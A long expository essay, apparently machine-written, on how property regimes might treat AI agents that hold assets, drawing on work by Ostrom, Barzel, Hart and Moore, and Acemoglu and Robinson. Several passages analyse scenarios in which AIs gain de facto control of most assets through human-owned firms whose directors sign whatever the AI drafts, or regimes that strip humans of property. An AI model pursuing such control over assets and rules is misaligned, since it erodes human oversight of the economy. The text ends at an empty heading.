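# How property rights could evolve when AI agents hold economic assets

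## What it takes for an AI agent to hold property

A property regime is the set of rules for who may own things, what they may own, which rights ownership carries and who enforces them. Nearly every owner today is a human or an organisation that humans run, so AI agents do not fit easily into existing regimes. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can take actions with economic effect, such as paying, trading or hiring. Some AI agents can control money without a person approving each payment.

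Suppose an AI agent runs on a rented server and sells answers to customers' questions. Its developer arranged for the software to generate its own cryptographic key, and nobody else has a copy. The key controls a digital wallet containing $50,000. The wallet is an address on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Moving the money requires a signature made with the key, so the agent can spend it and the developer can't. The network checks that the signature is valid but can't check whether a human made it. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, a proposal for building markets on this basis, points out that anyone who generates a pair of keys can transact without a government document or a sponsoring institution.

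Whether the agent owns the money depends on what ownership means. Only the agent can spend it, which is most of what people want from owning money. But if a swindler tricked the agent into revealing the key, the agent could not go to court to get the money back. A more exact answer requires considering the parts of ownership separately.

### The bundle of rights

The standard way of doing so comes from the study of fishing grounds. The political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom wanted to describe fishers who plainly had some rights over their waters without owning them outright. Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, separated five rights:

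- access, the right to enter the property;
- withdrawal, the right to take its products, such as fish;
- management, the right to regulate how others use it and to improve it;
- exclusion, the right to decide who gets access;
- alienation, the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

People can hold these rights separately, though in fisheries the rights tend to accumulate in a regular order. The table lists the four positions that Schlager and Ostrom named, each with one of their examples and an AI agent in a comparable position.

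| Position | Rights | Fishers | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | Access and withdrawal | Alaskan salmon fishers with state permits | Pays a firm's invoices within limits that a manager sets |
| Claimant | The same, plus management | Net fishers of Jambudwip, India, who agree on where each crew may set its net | Also sets the spending rules for other software that uses the account |
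| Proprietor | The same, plus exclusion | Newfoundland cod fishers, who admit only locals to the lottery for fishing spots | Also decides which people and programs may draw on the account |
| Owner | The same, plus alienation | Lobster fishers of Ascension Bay, Mexico, who sell plots to one another | Can also sell or lease control of the account |

A human can grant an agent the rights down to any row and keep the rest. An agent's row doesn't depend on how much money it handles. The important step is from using a resource under someone else's rules to having a say in those rules. Alaskan fishers may sell their permits freely, but they still count as authorised users because the legislature wrote the rules and a commission decides how many permits exist. An agent that may spend all of a $50,000 budget is also an authorised user if a manager can cut the budget tomorrow.

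An AI agent with a wallet seems to have the practical powers of an owner. It can see the balance, pay money out, set its own spending rules, refuse everyone else access and transfer the wallet to a buyer. But it may not have the rights of one, because a right, as Schlager and Ostrom use the word, implies that somebody else has a duty to respect it, and it is hard to say who owes the agent that duty. They call people who use a resource without rights at any level "squatters". A squatter may do very well for years, but has no authority to fall back on when a rightful holder turns up.

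### Legal title and de facto control

Legal title is ownership that courts recognise and enforce. De facto control is the practical ability to use, move or withhold an asset, whether or not the law recognises that control.

De facto control can be worth a lot, but it can also be lost. The state of Maine owns the lobster grounds off its coast, and anyone with a licence may fish there, but lobstermen in many harbours kept outsiders away by cutting the ropes on the outsiders' traps. In a comparison reported by Schlager and Ostrom, three defended grounds yielded 60 percent more lobsters per trap than three neighbouring open ones. Lobstermen on the defended grounds earned about $22,900 a year, compared with $16,400 on the open ones, although the income figures come from only 27 people. Fishers at Valença in Brazil shared out their estuary by drawing lots, which worked for decades until a government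 loan scheme let wealthier locals buy nylon nets and send in their own crews. People shot at one another, the informal rules collapsed, and the fishers eventually abandoned the exhausted fishery.

The economist Yoram Barzel built a theory on the difference between economic and legal rights. Barzel and Allen (2023), in *Economic Property Rights*, define an economic right as a person's ability, in expected terms, to exercise a choice over a thing. A legal right is a person's authority under the law to exercise that choice. People ultimately want the economic right, and the legal right is one means of getting it, usually a good one because police and courts enforce it. But a legal right is neither necessary nor sufficient for an economic one. A thief has the economic right to a stolen car without the legal right, while the car's owner has only the legal right.

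The phrase "in expected terms" makes the economic right a matter of degree. *Economic Property Rights* sets out a person's holdings as a grid, with a row for each attribute of the asset and a column for each kind of right. Each cell contains a number between zero and one, which is the probability that the person's choice will prevail. Several people can have positive numbers in the same cell. On this account, employees who print their Christmas letters on the office copier are part owners of the copier in the economic sense. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the company hosting the server finds a way to copy the key and empties the wallet before the agent spends anything. The agent's right to spend the money has a strength of 0.9, and the hosting company has a right of 0.1, even though it has never legally owned the money.

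In *Much of the 'Economics of Property Rights' Devalues Property and Legal Rights*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2015) objects to calling any of this property. He argues that control without law is only possession, and that property requires at least three parties, two who trade and a state with authority over them. He concedes that the dispute is partly about words, but he also makes two substantive points. The first is that people respect property partly because they think the law is legitimate, and not only because they fear punishment. The second is that owners can borrow against registered property, which possessors generally cannot do. Barzel (2015) replies in *What are 'property rights', and why do they matter?* that his own two notions of property rights describe how people behave, without judging how they ought to behave, and that neither kind of right is ever complete.

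Hodgson's point about motives seems more important for AI agents. Someone who would never steal a neighbour's wallet may have no qualms about draining a program's. If so, an agent without title has to rely on secrecy and code for protection that human owners get mostly from other people's habit of respecting property, and the probability in its cell is lower than the quality of its cryptography suggests.

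### Why a company can own a warehouse

Only a legal person can hold title to property. A legal person is an entity that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) says that Western law traditionally divides the world into persons and things, with nothing in between. Human beings are natural persons from birth, and companies and states are artificial persons.

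A legal person doesn't need to be able to manage its own affairs. Infants are what Kurki calls passive legal persons, who have rights that others administer for them. A baby who inherits $50,000 owns the money but can't spend it. An AI agent with a wallet can spend the money in it, even though the agent owns nothing.

A company can own property even though it has no mind. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, traces corporate legal personality back to medieval guilds and church bodies, where it gave an enterprise continuity and limited the risk to its members. For example, a company keeps its warehouse when a shareholder dies. Theorists have long disagreed about what kind of person a company is. Some regard it as shorthand for the people who have agreed to act together. Others see a creation of the state, "invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", as the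 US Supreme Court put it in 1819. A third school holds that companies develop real interests of their own. Courts have managed without settling the question, and under all three accounts the state decides whom to recognise as a legal person.

Even if AI agents lack minds, that alone would not stop a legislature from letting them own property. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and, for now, none should. His reason is that a company's decisions can be traced to human beings, whereas an AI person might give its makers someone else to blame. If a self-driving car were liable for its own crashes and owned nothing, the victims would win in court but collect nothing. An agent with $50,000 could pay them something, but its makers might still use it to avoid blame.

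There are also positions between person and thing, even if the traditional scheme doesn't allow for them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) borrows from Schlager and Ostrom and treats personhood, like property, as a bundle that lawmakers can split. Its model is the ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay for damage the ship has caused, so that victims don't have to find an owner behind a chain of foreign shell companies. The paper's hypothetical example is an agent that earns enough to pay its own server bills, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. A court could seize the agent's working capital in the same way. It is therefore quite possible that the law will make agents liable with the assets they control before it protects those assets for them.

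### Who decides what the contract leaves open

No list of rights is complete, because no contract covers every situation. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore based their account of ownership on this. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), they take ownership to confer residual control, the right to decide how an asset is used wherever the contract does not specify it. In their model, this amounts to the power to exclude others from the asset. They separate it from the right to the asset's profits, which anyone can acquire by contract.

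Their example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and one rich customer. The chef can spend 100 to learn a special cuisine and then provide a service worth 240 to the customer. No long-term contract is possible, so the parties bargain afterwards and split the gain equally among those whose agreement is needed. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the customer, expects a third of 240, which is 80, and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains with the customer alone, expects 120 and learns it. The two cases differ only in who has the power to keep the chef off the yacht.

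An AI agent is usually in the chef's position, because it can do nothing without a computer. The agent with the wallet has residual control over its coins, but the hosting company has residual control over the machine the agent runs on. If the company switches the machine off and no copy of the key survives elsewhere, the $50,000 stays on the ledger and nobody can move it.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply this reasoning to a more ordinary case, in which a person lets an agent work inside her accounts with shops, banks or messaging services. The agent does not own the account, and its authority comes entirely from hers. Zhang and Xu define a delegation right as the account holder's right to authorise such an agent, with four limits. She can revoke the permission, she remains the account holder, the agent can do nothing that she may not do herself, and the right covers only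 how she uses the account. Most terms of service were written for people who operate their accounts themselves, so the residual control at stake is the right to decide whether an agent may operate them instead.

In Zhang and Xu's model, the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform each invest first and bargain later. Each receives its Shapley value, which is the average of what a party adds over all the orders in which the three could come together. If the platform may ban agents at will, the user and the provider can create no value without it. If the user has a protected right to delegate, those two can create some value by themselves. With investments held fixed, each then gains a sixth of that value from the platform's share, which gives both more reason to invest. But under such a right the provider takes too little care, because it doesn't bear the full cost of fraud,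 leaks or overload. Zhang and Xu propose a conditional rule, under which the platform must admit agents that meet a verifiable safety standard and may refuse the rest.

In the baseline simulation, welfare falls short of the best attainable level by 19.5 percent when platforms decide, 17.5 percent when users decide and 9.5 percent under certification. The parameters were chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so the numbers don't measure any real market, but the pattern is still informative. Giving users control helps only a little. Most of the improvement comes from a certification standard that pushes the provider to invest nearly twice as much, which the provider might not do without a subsidy or some other inducement. The party labelled "AI Agent" in the model is the firm that supplies the software, and the software itself does not bargain or receive anything.

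### Three agents with money

An agent that buys groceries on its user's card is the easy case, because the user only lends it the rights of access and withdrawal. Even the user's own rights are incomplete, since the bank sets the spending limit and doesn't let her sell the card. If the agent mistakenly orders forty melons, the law treats the mistake as hers, much as Chesterman says a slip of the pen binds the writer. Title and the power to revoke remain with humans and their organisations, while the question about platforms remains open.

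An AI agent that controls a wallet holding $50,000 can do nearly everything an owner could do with the money, but it has no legal property rights in it. A court deciding who owned the money would look for a human or a company behind the agent, perhaps the developer or the customers who paid in. The court might identify an owner and still be unable to move the money without the wallet's key.

The third case is a company whose decisions an AI makes. The company holds valid legal title to the assets. Xu regards this route as a poor substitute for real autonomy, because shell companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. That is true as long as those humans are willing and able to overrule the AI. If they sign whatever it drafts, the AI has de facto control of the assets, and the courts will defend them against every outsider, a protection the wallet lacks. In Barzel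 and Allen's terms, this may be the strongest economic right of the three, and it requires no change in the legal status of AI. It is also the easiest to undo from within, since a shareholder who starts paying attention can ask a judge to enforce her vote.

These cases are compatible with very different futures, which differ on three questions. The first is whether only humans and their organisations can hold title, or AIs can too. The second is whether the group of owners tends to grow or shrink over time. If it shrinks, it could in principle exclude humans as easily as AIs. The third is how far the starting point decides the outcome. On Monhegan Island, off Maine, lobstermen had long defended their waters by cutting the ropes on outsiders' traps. They then persuaded the legislature to close those waters by law for half the year, which gave their control the backing of the state. At Valença,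 by contrast, the state's loans went to the newcomers.

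## Inclusive and exclusive property regimes

Suppose a legislature declares that AI agents may own property, and the agent with $50,000 in its wallet buys a small warehouse. The land registry refuses to record the sale because the new statute covers only money and digital tokens. The legislature extends the statute to land, but then a squatter moves in, and the court won't hear the agent unless a human sues on its behalf. A human does, and the agent wins, but two years later a new government repeals the statute and takes the warehouse. Until the repeal, AIs had a legal right to own property, even though this agent at first could not register its purchase and could never sue on its own.

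In an inclusive property regime, both humans and AIs may own things, and courts enforce their ownership under rules that apply to everyone who meets a stated condition, rather than as a favour that officials grant case by case. An exclusive regime reserves ownership for one class of actor, such as humans only or AIs only. Most real regimes will mix the two, so it helps to describe them along four dimensions: who may own property, which assets they may own, whether they can have their ownership enforced, and how secure their holdings are against changes in the rules.

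### The four dimensions

Lawmakers have changed who can own property before, for married women among others, and they need not limit ownership to humans and companies. The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of struggle, as Leibo and colleagues recount. Unlike rivers, AIs are hard to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. If the original owned $50,000, a rule that "each AI may own property" doesn't settle who owns the money after the copying.

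The law can expand what counts as property without changing who can own it. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things someone can physically possess and claims someone can enforce by suing. A digital token fits neither category well. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for new legal infrastructure, describes an Act of December 2025 which confirmed that, in England and Wales, a thing can be property even if it fits neither. Under a Scottish Act of 2026, whoever controls a digital asset is presumed to own it unless someone proves otherwise. An AI agent with a wallet probably gains nothing from this presumption, which can only favour someone the law already allows to own property.

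An owner also needs somebody to enforce the title. In the early United States, anyone who paid the standard fee could get a patent and call on the state to defend it. *Rents and Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2019) treats this as a good example of an inclusive institution. *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) describes the opposite, judicial systems with so much red tape that bribes consume nearly the full value of a case. In such a system, a poor litigant may have the same title on paper as a rich one but be less able to enforce it.

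Security against rule changes means that a title valid today will still be valid next year. At independence in 1980, a small number of white Zimbabweans held much of the country's wealth. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the new political elite around Robert Mugabe seized those assets and then dismantled democracy to keep them. Valid title gave the owners little protection because the people taking the assets also controlled the rules.

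A property regime can be inclusive in some respects and exclusive in others, so regimes don't fall on a single scale. One country might let AIs own anything but hear lawsuits only from humans, while another might let AIs own only dollars in regulated accounts but protect those accounts in its constitution. The first is more inclusive about assets, and the second about enforcement and security. An agent with a ten-year project would probably prefer the second, since it could count on having the money at the end.

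### Two older ideas of openness

Acemoglu and Robinson use "inclusive" differently, to describe economic institutions that give a broad cross-section of society incentives and opportunities. Extractive institutions don't, and they usually enrich whoever set them up. Their example of extraction is Telmex, the Mexican telephone company that Carlos Slim acquired in 1990 with its landline monopoly intact. Economic institutions depend on political ones, which Acemoglu and Robinson call inclusive if power is widely spread and the state is strong enough to enforce its rules. Somalia doesn't qualify because it has almost no state, and China doesn't because few people hold power.

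The society they have in mind consists of humans, so a country that reserves all property for humans could be fully inclusive in their sense while being exclusive in the sense used here. Conversely, a country could admit AIs as owners on equal terms and still let one firm monopolise the computers they run on. People writing about AI have also begun to use these terms in another sense. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, calls a firm's AI governance inclusive if, for example, its algorithms are transparent and the people affected have a say in their design, neither of which requires an AI to own anything.

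North and colleagues divide societies into limited and open access orders. In a limited access order, the powerful share out privileges, such as the right to trade or run a bank, and avoid fighting because violence would destroy the profits. In an open access order, any citizen may form a company, a party or a church and expect the state to support it. North and colleagues define an open access order as one where most of the population are citizens, though they think it could sustain itself if only a third were. A society where only 5 percent have the rights of citizens is likely to be a limited access order.

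It isn't clear how to apply those percentages to AIs. Suppose 8 billion humans share an economy with 80 billion AI agents, and only the AIs may own property or form companies. If the agents count as people, 91 percent of the population has access, and a regime that excludes every human looks like an open access order. The headcounts don't apply to such an economy, though the parts of the theory that rest on competition among organisations may still apply.

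### When do the powerful extend rights?

The two theories disagree about why people who hold privileges ever share them. Acemoglu and Robinson say that elites do so only when forced. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written for the award to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, gives a simple model of the argument. A small elite rules over the masses. Everyone has the same asset, which yields, for example, 10 in the formal economy or 6 in the informal one. The elite sets taxes after people have invested, and it can take everything the masses earn in the formal economy but only half of what they earn in the informal one. The masses foresee this, move into the informal economy and keep 3 each.

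The masses could also revolt, which always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. If more than 30 percent of the economy would survive, each of them would get more than 3, so the threat is credible. The elite then prefers to hand over political power peacefully. Promising lower taxes wouldn't be enough, because the elite would gain by breaking the promise once the masses had invested. If promises were binding, the elite would never share power, since it could sell low taxes to the masses and keep ruling.

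North and colleagues think that elites extend rights when they benefit from doing so. Their example is the joint-stock company. A share is worth more if its owner can sell it to anyone, and a buyer will pay full price only if the courts protect a commoner's share as well as they protect a duke's. The nobles who held stock therefore had a reason to want rules that covered all stockholders, and then to admit a few wealthy outsiders. They say this becomes possible once a society has met three "doorstep conditions": the rule of law among elites, organisations that outlive their founders, and consolidated control over the means of violence.

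Some of this applies quite directly to AIs, since those without title can also retreat into the informal economy. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, worries about a tax-filing program whose owner nobody can identify, so that its income goes untaxed and it undercuts competitors that pay tax. Humans might recognise AI owners partly to bring such business into the formal economy. The stockholder argument also applies, because a human selling a building gains from an extra bidder even if that bidder is an AI. The problem of promises applies to both sides, because humans who promise to pay an AI that can't sue them are in the elite's position in the model, and so are AIs that promise to respect human property after becoming more powerful than humans.

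Other parts of the model don't carry over to AI. The elite in the model can hide all its income, so when it gives up control, it loses only its power to tax others. That assumption makes sharing power look safe for the elite, but Zimbabwe shows that the assumption can fail. An elite also can't choose what the masses want, whereas AI developers have at least some influence over what their systems pursue.

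Acemoglu and Robinson would also object to granting AIs property while denying them a political voice. They think open markets are unstable when few people hold political power. South Korea resolved this tension by spreading power more widely, while they expect China to become more extractive. Their reason is that concentrated power eventually gets abused. This applies less to an electorate of billions of humans, whose power is less concentrated than a ruling party's, although they might still vote to take AI property.

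The evidence on voting rights favours the view that elites grant them under pressure. The Academy reports strong evidence that democratic reforms follow temporary economic slumps and are more likely after large popular mobilisations. For property rights in the next several years, the stockholder mechanism seems the better guide, because AI agents can't credibly threaten a revolution at present but some have money to spend.

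### Six candidate regimes

Property rights could be limited to humans or open to everyone, but other arrangements are possible. *The case for AI property rights*, an online essay by guive, lists three that could replace the existing system: property rights only for entities with superhuman ability to coordinate, only for AIs, or only for a single superintelligence. Three other arrangements keep humans as owners.

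| Regime | Who may own | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Humans, and organisations that humans own or govern | AIs are themselves property |
| Equal terms | Humans and AIs | The same assets, courts and safeguards for both |
| AI owners under limits | Humans and AIs | AIs face caps, barred classes of asset or a compulsory human guarantor |
| Capable coordinators only | Entities above a threshold of ability to coordinate | Humans and weaker AIs are both shut out |
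| AIs only | Every AI, whatever its skills | Humans may use things but not own them |
| Single owner | One entity | Everyone else depends on its permission |

Under the humans-only regime, an AI cannot own property and can itself be owned. Fagan proposes that when nobody can trace the owner of a program running in the cloud, it should go to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody of it. If the program isn't worth the trouble of capturing, the government or a charity could offer a bounty. Whoever captured the agent with the wallet would presumably also get its $50,000.

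Equal terms means that every owner must meet the same conditions, which can be demanding. A law could require every owner to have a registered address and still qualify as inclusive, because an AI can have one. Requiring a birth certificate would exclude AIs even if the law never mentioned them.

The regime with limits can take several forms. A cap on what any one AI may own is easy to evade if the AI can copy itself and divide its holdings among the copies. A cap on what all AIs may own together avoids that problem, although officials would still have to know which owners were AIs. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) proposes a collective cap on votes, so that AI agents together could never hold more than a fixed fraction of the voting power in an online organisation. Limits by asset class require a check on each purchase. Arbel and colleagues describe a public registry that could show that an agent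 may deal in one class of asset but not another, or commit its company to no more than $10,000. Any transaction beyond the agent's permissions would fail. They intend the registry as a check on an agent's authority to act for a company, but a legislature could also use it to restrict what AIs own.

Requiring a human guarantor is, in theory, the mildest restriction. *Toward Web 4.0* reports a proposal by the legal scholar Baeyaert to recognise AIs only in particular domains, with humans remaining ultimately liable. How much this limits an AI depends on how many people are willing to act as guarantors. Xu observes that an agent already needs a legal entity to sponsor it before it can use ordinary financial services, and a sponsor that can withdraw at any time has a lot of influence over what the agent does.

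Humans would lose their property both in a regime where only AIs can own things and in one where ownership requires exceptional ability to coordinate. A simple shopping bot would keep its property in the first but lose it in the second. In a single-owner regime, the owner would have nobody to trade with, so its holdings wouldn't count as property on Hodgson's definition. Whether any of these three regimes could come about depends mostly on how fast AI advances and how well AIs can act together.

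### Testing the definitions

When parents leave a house in trust for their child, the trustee holds the formal title, collects the rent and decides when to sell. The child decides nothing, but the property regime still includes her, because a court will make the trustee repay any trust money the trustee spends for personal benefit. An AI could have property on the same basis. If a human manages an account for an AI and a court would stop the human from emptying it, the AI is an owner under limits. If the human could legally empty the account, the regime is humans-only, even if the human never does so. A law could also keep an AI under a trustee indefinitely, whereas the child will take control when she grows up.

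A property regime can include someone as an owner but exclude them from one class of asset, as when a foreigner may own cars and shares but not land. How much the exclusion matters depends on the asset. The foreigner can still rent a flat and live comfortably. For AIs, the equivalent of land is computing hardware. An AI that may own anything except computers could become very rich but would still depend on its hosting company.

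A property regime can remain humans-only even if it allows companies with no human managers, as long as humans own them. Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, but Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by a consensus algorithm. Arbel and colleagues propose a form designed for AIs, the "A-corp". It would be a legal person, and AI managers would run it using a digital certificate that authenticates each of its actions. The law would require identifiable humans to own it. If an A-corp bought a warehouse, the company would own the warehouse and humans would own the company. The regime would no longer be humans-only if the law let AIs hold the shares.

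That classification describes only legal title. If most firms became A-corps and their shareholders rarely interfered, AIs would in practice control most of the economy's assets, even under a regime that does not allow AIs to own property.

Suppose a woman owns shares that the courts protect, in a country where she has no say in the laws. Entrepreneurs in China have been in roughly this position since 1978. She is included with respect to owners, assets and enforcement, but how long that will last is uncertain. A vote would make her holdings more secure but would not guarantee their safety. A foreign investor who can't vote may be quite safe because the government wants more investment, and may be safer than a voter in a small minority. Humans would be in the shareholder's position if they kept legal title to their property in an economy whose rules AIs wrote, and AIs would be in it today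 if legislatures let them own property but not vote.

### Inclusion is not equality

A regime that lets everyone own property can still leave some people with almost nothing. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the poorest half of the world's people own 2 percent of its net wealth. Many of them live where the state enforces property rights badly or not at all, so the figure doesn't only reflect inequality among people with equal rights. But wealth is also very unequal in countries where courts protect a poor person's savings account and a billionaire's portfolio under the same law.

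The same could happen between humans and AIs. If humans' share of an economy's wealth falls from 90 percent to 1 percent without anyone taking their property, the regime has been inclusive throughout. Governments can respond to such a change without altering who may own property. In response to the worry that A-corps would concentrate wealth, Arbel and colleagues note that the state could tax them and redistribute the proceeds. That depends on humans still controlling the state, or on whoever does control it being willing to redistribute.

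A property regime can also be equal without being inclusive. A single owner of everything could pay each human the same generous allowance, and nobody would be poor. But the humans would have no title to the money until it arrived, and possibly none afterwards, so they would have no grounds to sue if the payments stopped.

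## How past institutions limit which arrangements can be reached

Even if everyone in a country agreed that humans and AIs should own property on equal terms, the country might be unable to make the change. Its registries, courts and tax offices developed to serve human owners, and changing them all would be expensive. The people who must approve each change might also reject an early step because of where they expect it to lead. A property regime is reachable if a country can move to it from its present regime through steps that those with power at each stage will accept.

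### What path dependence means

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, define a process as path dependent if an action at one time affects the set of choices available later. This is more exact than the way people often use the term, to mean only that history matters, which is true of almost everything. For institutions, path dependence usually means that an earlier choice makes a later one harder or rules it out.

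Suppose a land registry builds its database with a compulsory field for the owner's date of birth. Ten years later, the legislature allows AI agents to own land. The field doesn't prevent the reform, but somebody has to rebuild the database, retrain the clerks and fix every program that reads the old records. That extra work may outweigh the benefits of a reform that would otherwise have been barely worthwhile.

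The sociologist James Mahoney defines path dependence more narrowly. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), he reserves the term for sequences that begin with an accident, meaning an event that earlier conditions can't explain, and then unfold almost mechanically. The date-of-birth field wouldn't qualify, because the registry had an obvious reason to choose it when every individual owner was human. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* argues that scholars now apply the concept too broadly. That warning is fair here, since the law left out AIs because none existed when it developed, not by accident. The broader definition still describes the problem that reformers face, but it doesn't explain why an old choice persists.

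### What keeps an institution in place

*Path Dependence*, an overview on the economic history site EH.net, explains that new railway lines nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers preferred another. The economist Paul David identified three conditions that produce this result: the parts of the system have to work together, a technique becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and the investments are hard to undo. Property law seems to meet all three. A title is worth little unless banks, tax offices and bankruptcy courts recognise it, and lawyers spend years learning the existing rules.

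The economist Brian Arthur illustrated the second condition, which economists call increasing returns, with a numerical example that Liebowitz and Margolis reproduce. People choose one after another between technologies A and B. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B. Both improve with use, but B improves faster and is the better choice once more than thirty people have adopted it. The first person picks A, and each choice of A makes it more attractive to the next person, so nobody tries B.

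Something similar could happen with AI property. The first business that wants its AI agent to hold legal title directly will find that no bank or insurer has dealt with that arrangement, so its lawyers will set up a human-owned company to hold the assets instead. Each new company of this kind then makes banks more comfortable with the practice. No business wants to be the first to try direct title, even though it might be cheaper for a million agents.

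David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extends the argument from machines to organisations. People learn from shared experience what to expect of one another, so they can coordinate without anyone in charge. Organisations also need channels and codes for passing information, which David compares to durable equipment. For example, a bank clerk already knows how to handle a director's signature, but the bank would have to pay to train her to handle an AI agent's certificate.

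The economic historian Douglass North emphasised that institutions interlock and that people learn to profit from whatever the rules reward. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) includes his remark that if the rules reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Likewise, a law that required a human guarantor for every AI owner would create a profession of guarantors, who would soon have the money and the motive to defend the law, whatever its original purpose.

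The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that increasing returns are even stronger in politics than in markets, and that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse. The Sunlight Foundation lists his reasons: politics depends on collective action, it is dense with institutions, people in authority can use their position to gain more authority, and it is so complex that people struggle to learn from mistakes. The point about authority seems the most important for AI property. If only humans may own newspapers and fund campaigns, only humans can use them to influence the rules about who may own property. AIs that wrote the rules would have the same advantage.

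An institution may also last for different reasons from those that created it. Thelen (2013) credits this observation to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe and describes Mahoney's four explanations for persistence. People may calculate that change isn't worth the cost, the institution may perform a function in a larger system, a powerful group may protect it, or people may believe that it is right. Humans-only ownership began because there were no AI candidates. It could last because guarantors make money from it, or because voters come to feel that only a human can deserve to own a house. A cheaper registry would make change less expensive, but it wouldn't change the voters' minds.

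### Is harmful lock-in common?

Liebowitz and Margolis think economists have been too quick to find mistakes in history. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, each a stronger claim than the last.

| Degree | What it claims | Their illustration | A possible case in AI property |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, but does no harm | Someone parts his hair on the left for life | A registry identifies AIs by key instead of serial number, and either would have worked |
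| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | Buyers pick a video format before anyone knows that its rival will improve more | A law ties each title to one server, before anyone foresees that agents will run on thousands at once |
| Third | A better and feasible alternative was known, and people still missed it | Everyone would gain from switching formats, but each waits for the others | Every bank would save money with a common registry of AI owners, but none will join first |

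Only the third degree describes an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that such errors are rare because someone who knows of a better path can usually make money by leading others onto it. If Arthur's A and B are two towns, a landowner in B can offer cheap rents to the first firms and recover the loss from those that come later. Sony's Betamax video recorder had almost two years' head start in the United States, but VHS tapes could record for longer, and by mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax there by more than two to one. David's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which he said survived even though typists could recover the cost of retraining on a better layout in ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the history behind that claim and say that nobody has convincingly documented a case in which markets sustained an avoidable error.

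This objection is strong for products but weaker for property regimes. The landowner in town B profits because they own B, but nobody owns a rule such as "equal terms for humans and AIs", so nobody can subsidise its first users and collect from later ones. The closest equivalent is probably a small jurisdiction that earns registration fees by attracting AI-run businesses, but it can change only its own law. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves limit their finding to private markets and say that less is known about other settings.

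A second difficulty is that the deal has to be enforceable. AIs that wanted title could offer to pay humans for it, and both sides might gain, but neither could easily bind itself to keep the bargain. On Liebowitz and Margolis's strict definition, a deal that nobody can enforce isn't a feasible alternative, so failing to make it isn't an error. That seems right, but it implies that a new way to enforce promises could make more property regimes feasible.

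### Four kinds of gradual change

Path-dependent institutions can still change. When the British Labour Party was founded in 1900, it wanted to abolish the House of Lords, which consisted largely of hereditary aristocrats. Governments of several parties instead cut the chamber's powers, added members appointed for life and removed most of the hereditary ones. Mahoney and Thelen cite this case in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* because the chamber has since become a notable defender of civil liberties, a role that neither its early critics nor its early members intended.

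Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four modes of gradual change. They expect the mode to depend on whether defenders of the old rules can veto changes, and on how much discretion officials have in interpreting and enforcing those rules.

| Mode | What happens | Mahoney and Thelen's example | A possible example with AI property | Favourable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | New rules sit beside the old ones | Voluntary pensions added to public schemes in Europe | Company law stays as it is, but a new register lets agents own up to $10,000 in digital tokens | Strong vetoes, little discretion |
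| Drift | The rules stay the same while the world around them changes | Japan's ruling party didn't move parliamentary seats to the growing cities | Only humans and their companies hold title, but AIs make more and more of the companies' decisions | Strong vetoes, much discretion |
| Conversion | People put the existing rules to a new use | The YMCA turned from a religious mission into a community organisation | Lawyers use trusts designed for the care of pets to pay an AI's running costs | Weak vetoes, much discretion |
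| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Markets spread at the expense of state control in China | Traders move their assets to a private system that admits AI owners, until the old registries hold little of value | Weak vetoes, little discretion |

A new system can displace an old one suddenly, as in a revolution, or over decades if people switch one at a time.

A veto doesn't stop drift. Opponents of AI ownership could win every vote on legal title for twenty years while de facto control passed to the AI managers of human-owned companies. A legislature that wanted to keep property under human control would therefore need to pass new rules, such as requiring a human to understand and approve large transactions, and people with vetoes could block those rules as well.

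Conversion can make a weak law strong. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created an equal employment commission with very little power, as its opponents had insisted. Officials and civil rights groups took cases to court, and judges' broad readings of the law produced what Mahoney and Thelen describe as one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. A statute that let AI agents keep "funds necessary for their operation" could develop in the same way. A reserve for next month's server bill is clearly necessary, but a judge might later decide that a building for the servers or a ten-year reserve is necessary too.

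Mahoney and Thelen also doubt that institutions perpetuate themselves. They point to Suharto's rule in Indonesia, which lasted so long because he kept building and rebuilding coalitions to support it. By the same reasoning, even old and respected rules that protect human owners will need human supporters who can still organise.

### Refusing a step that looks like an improvement

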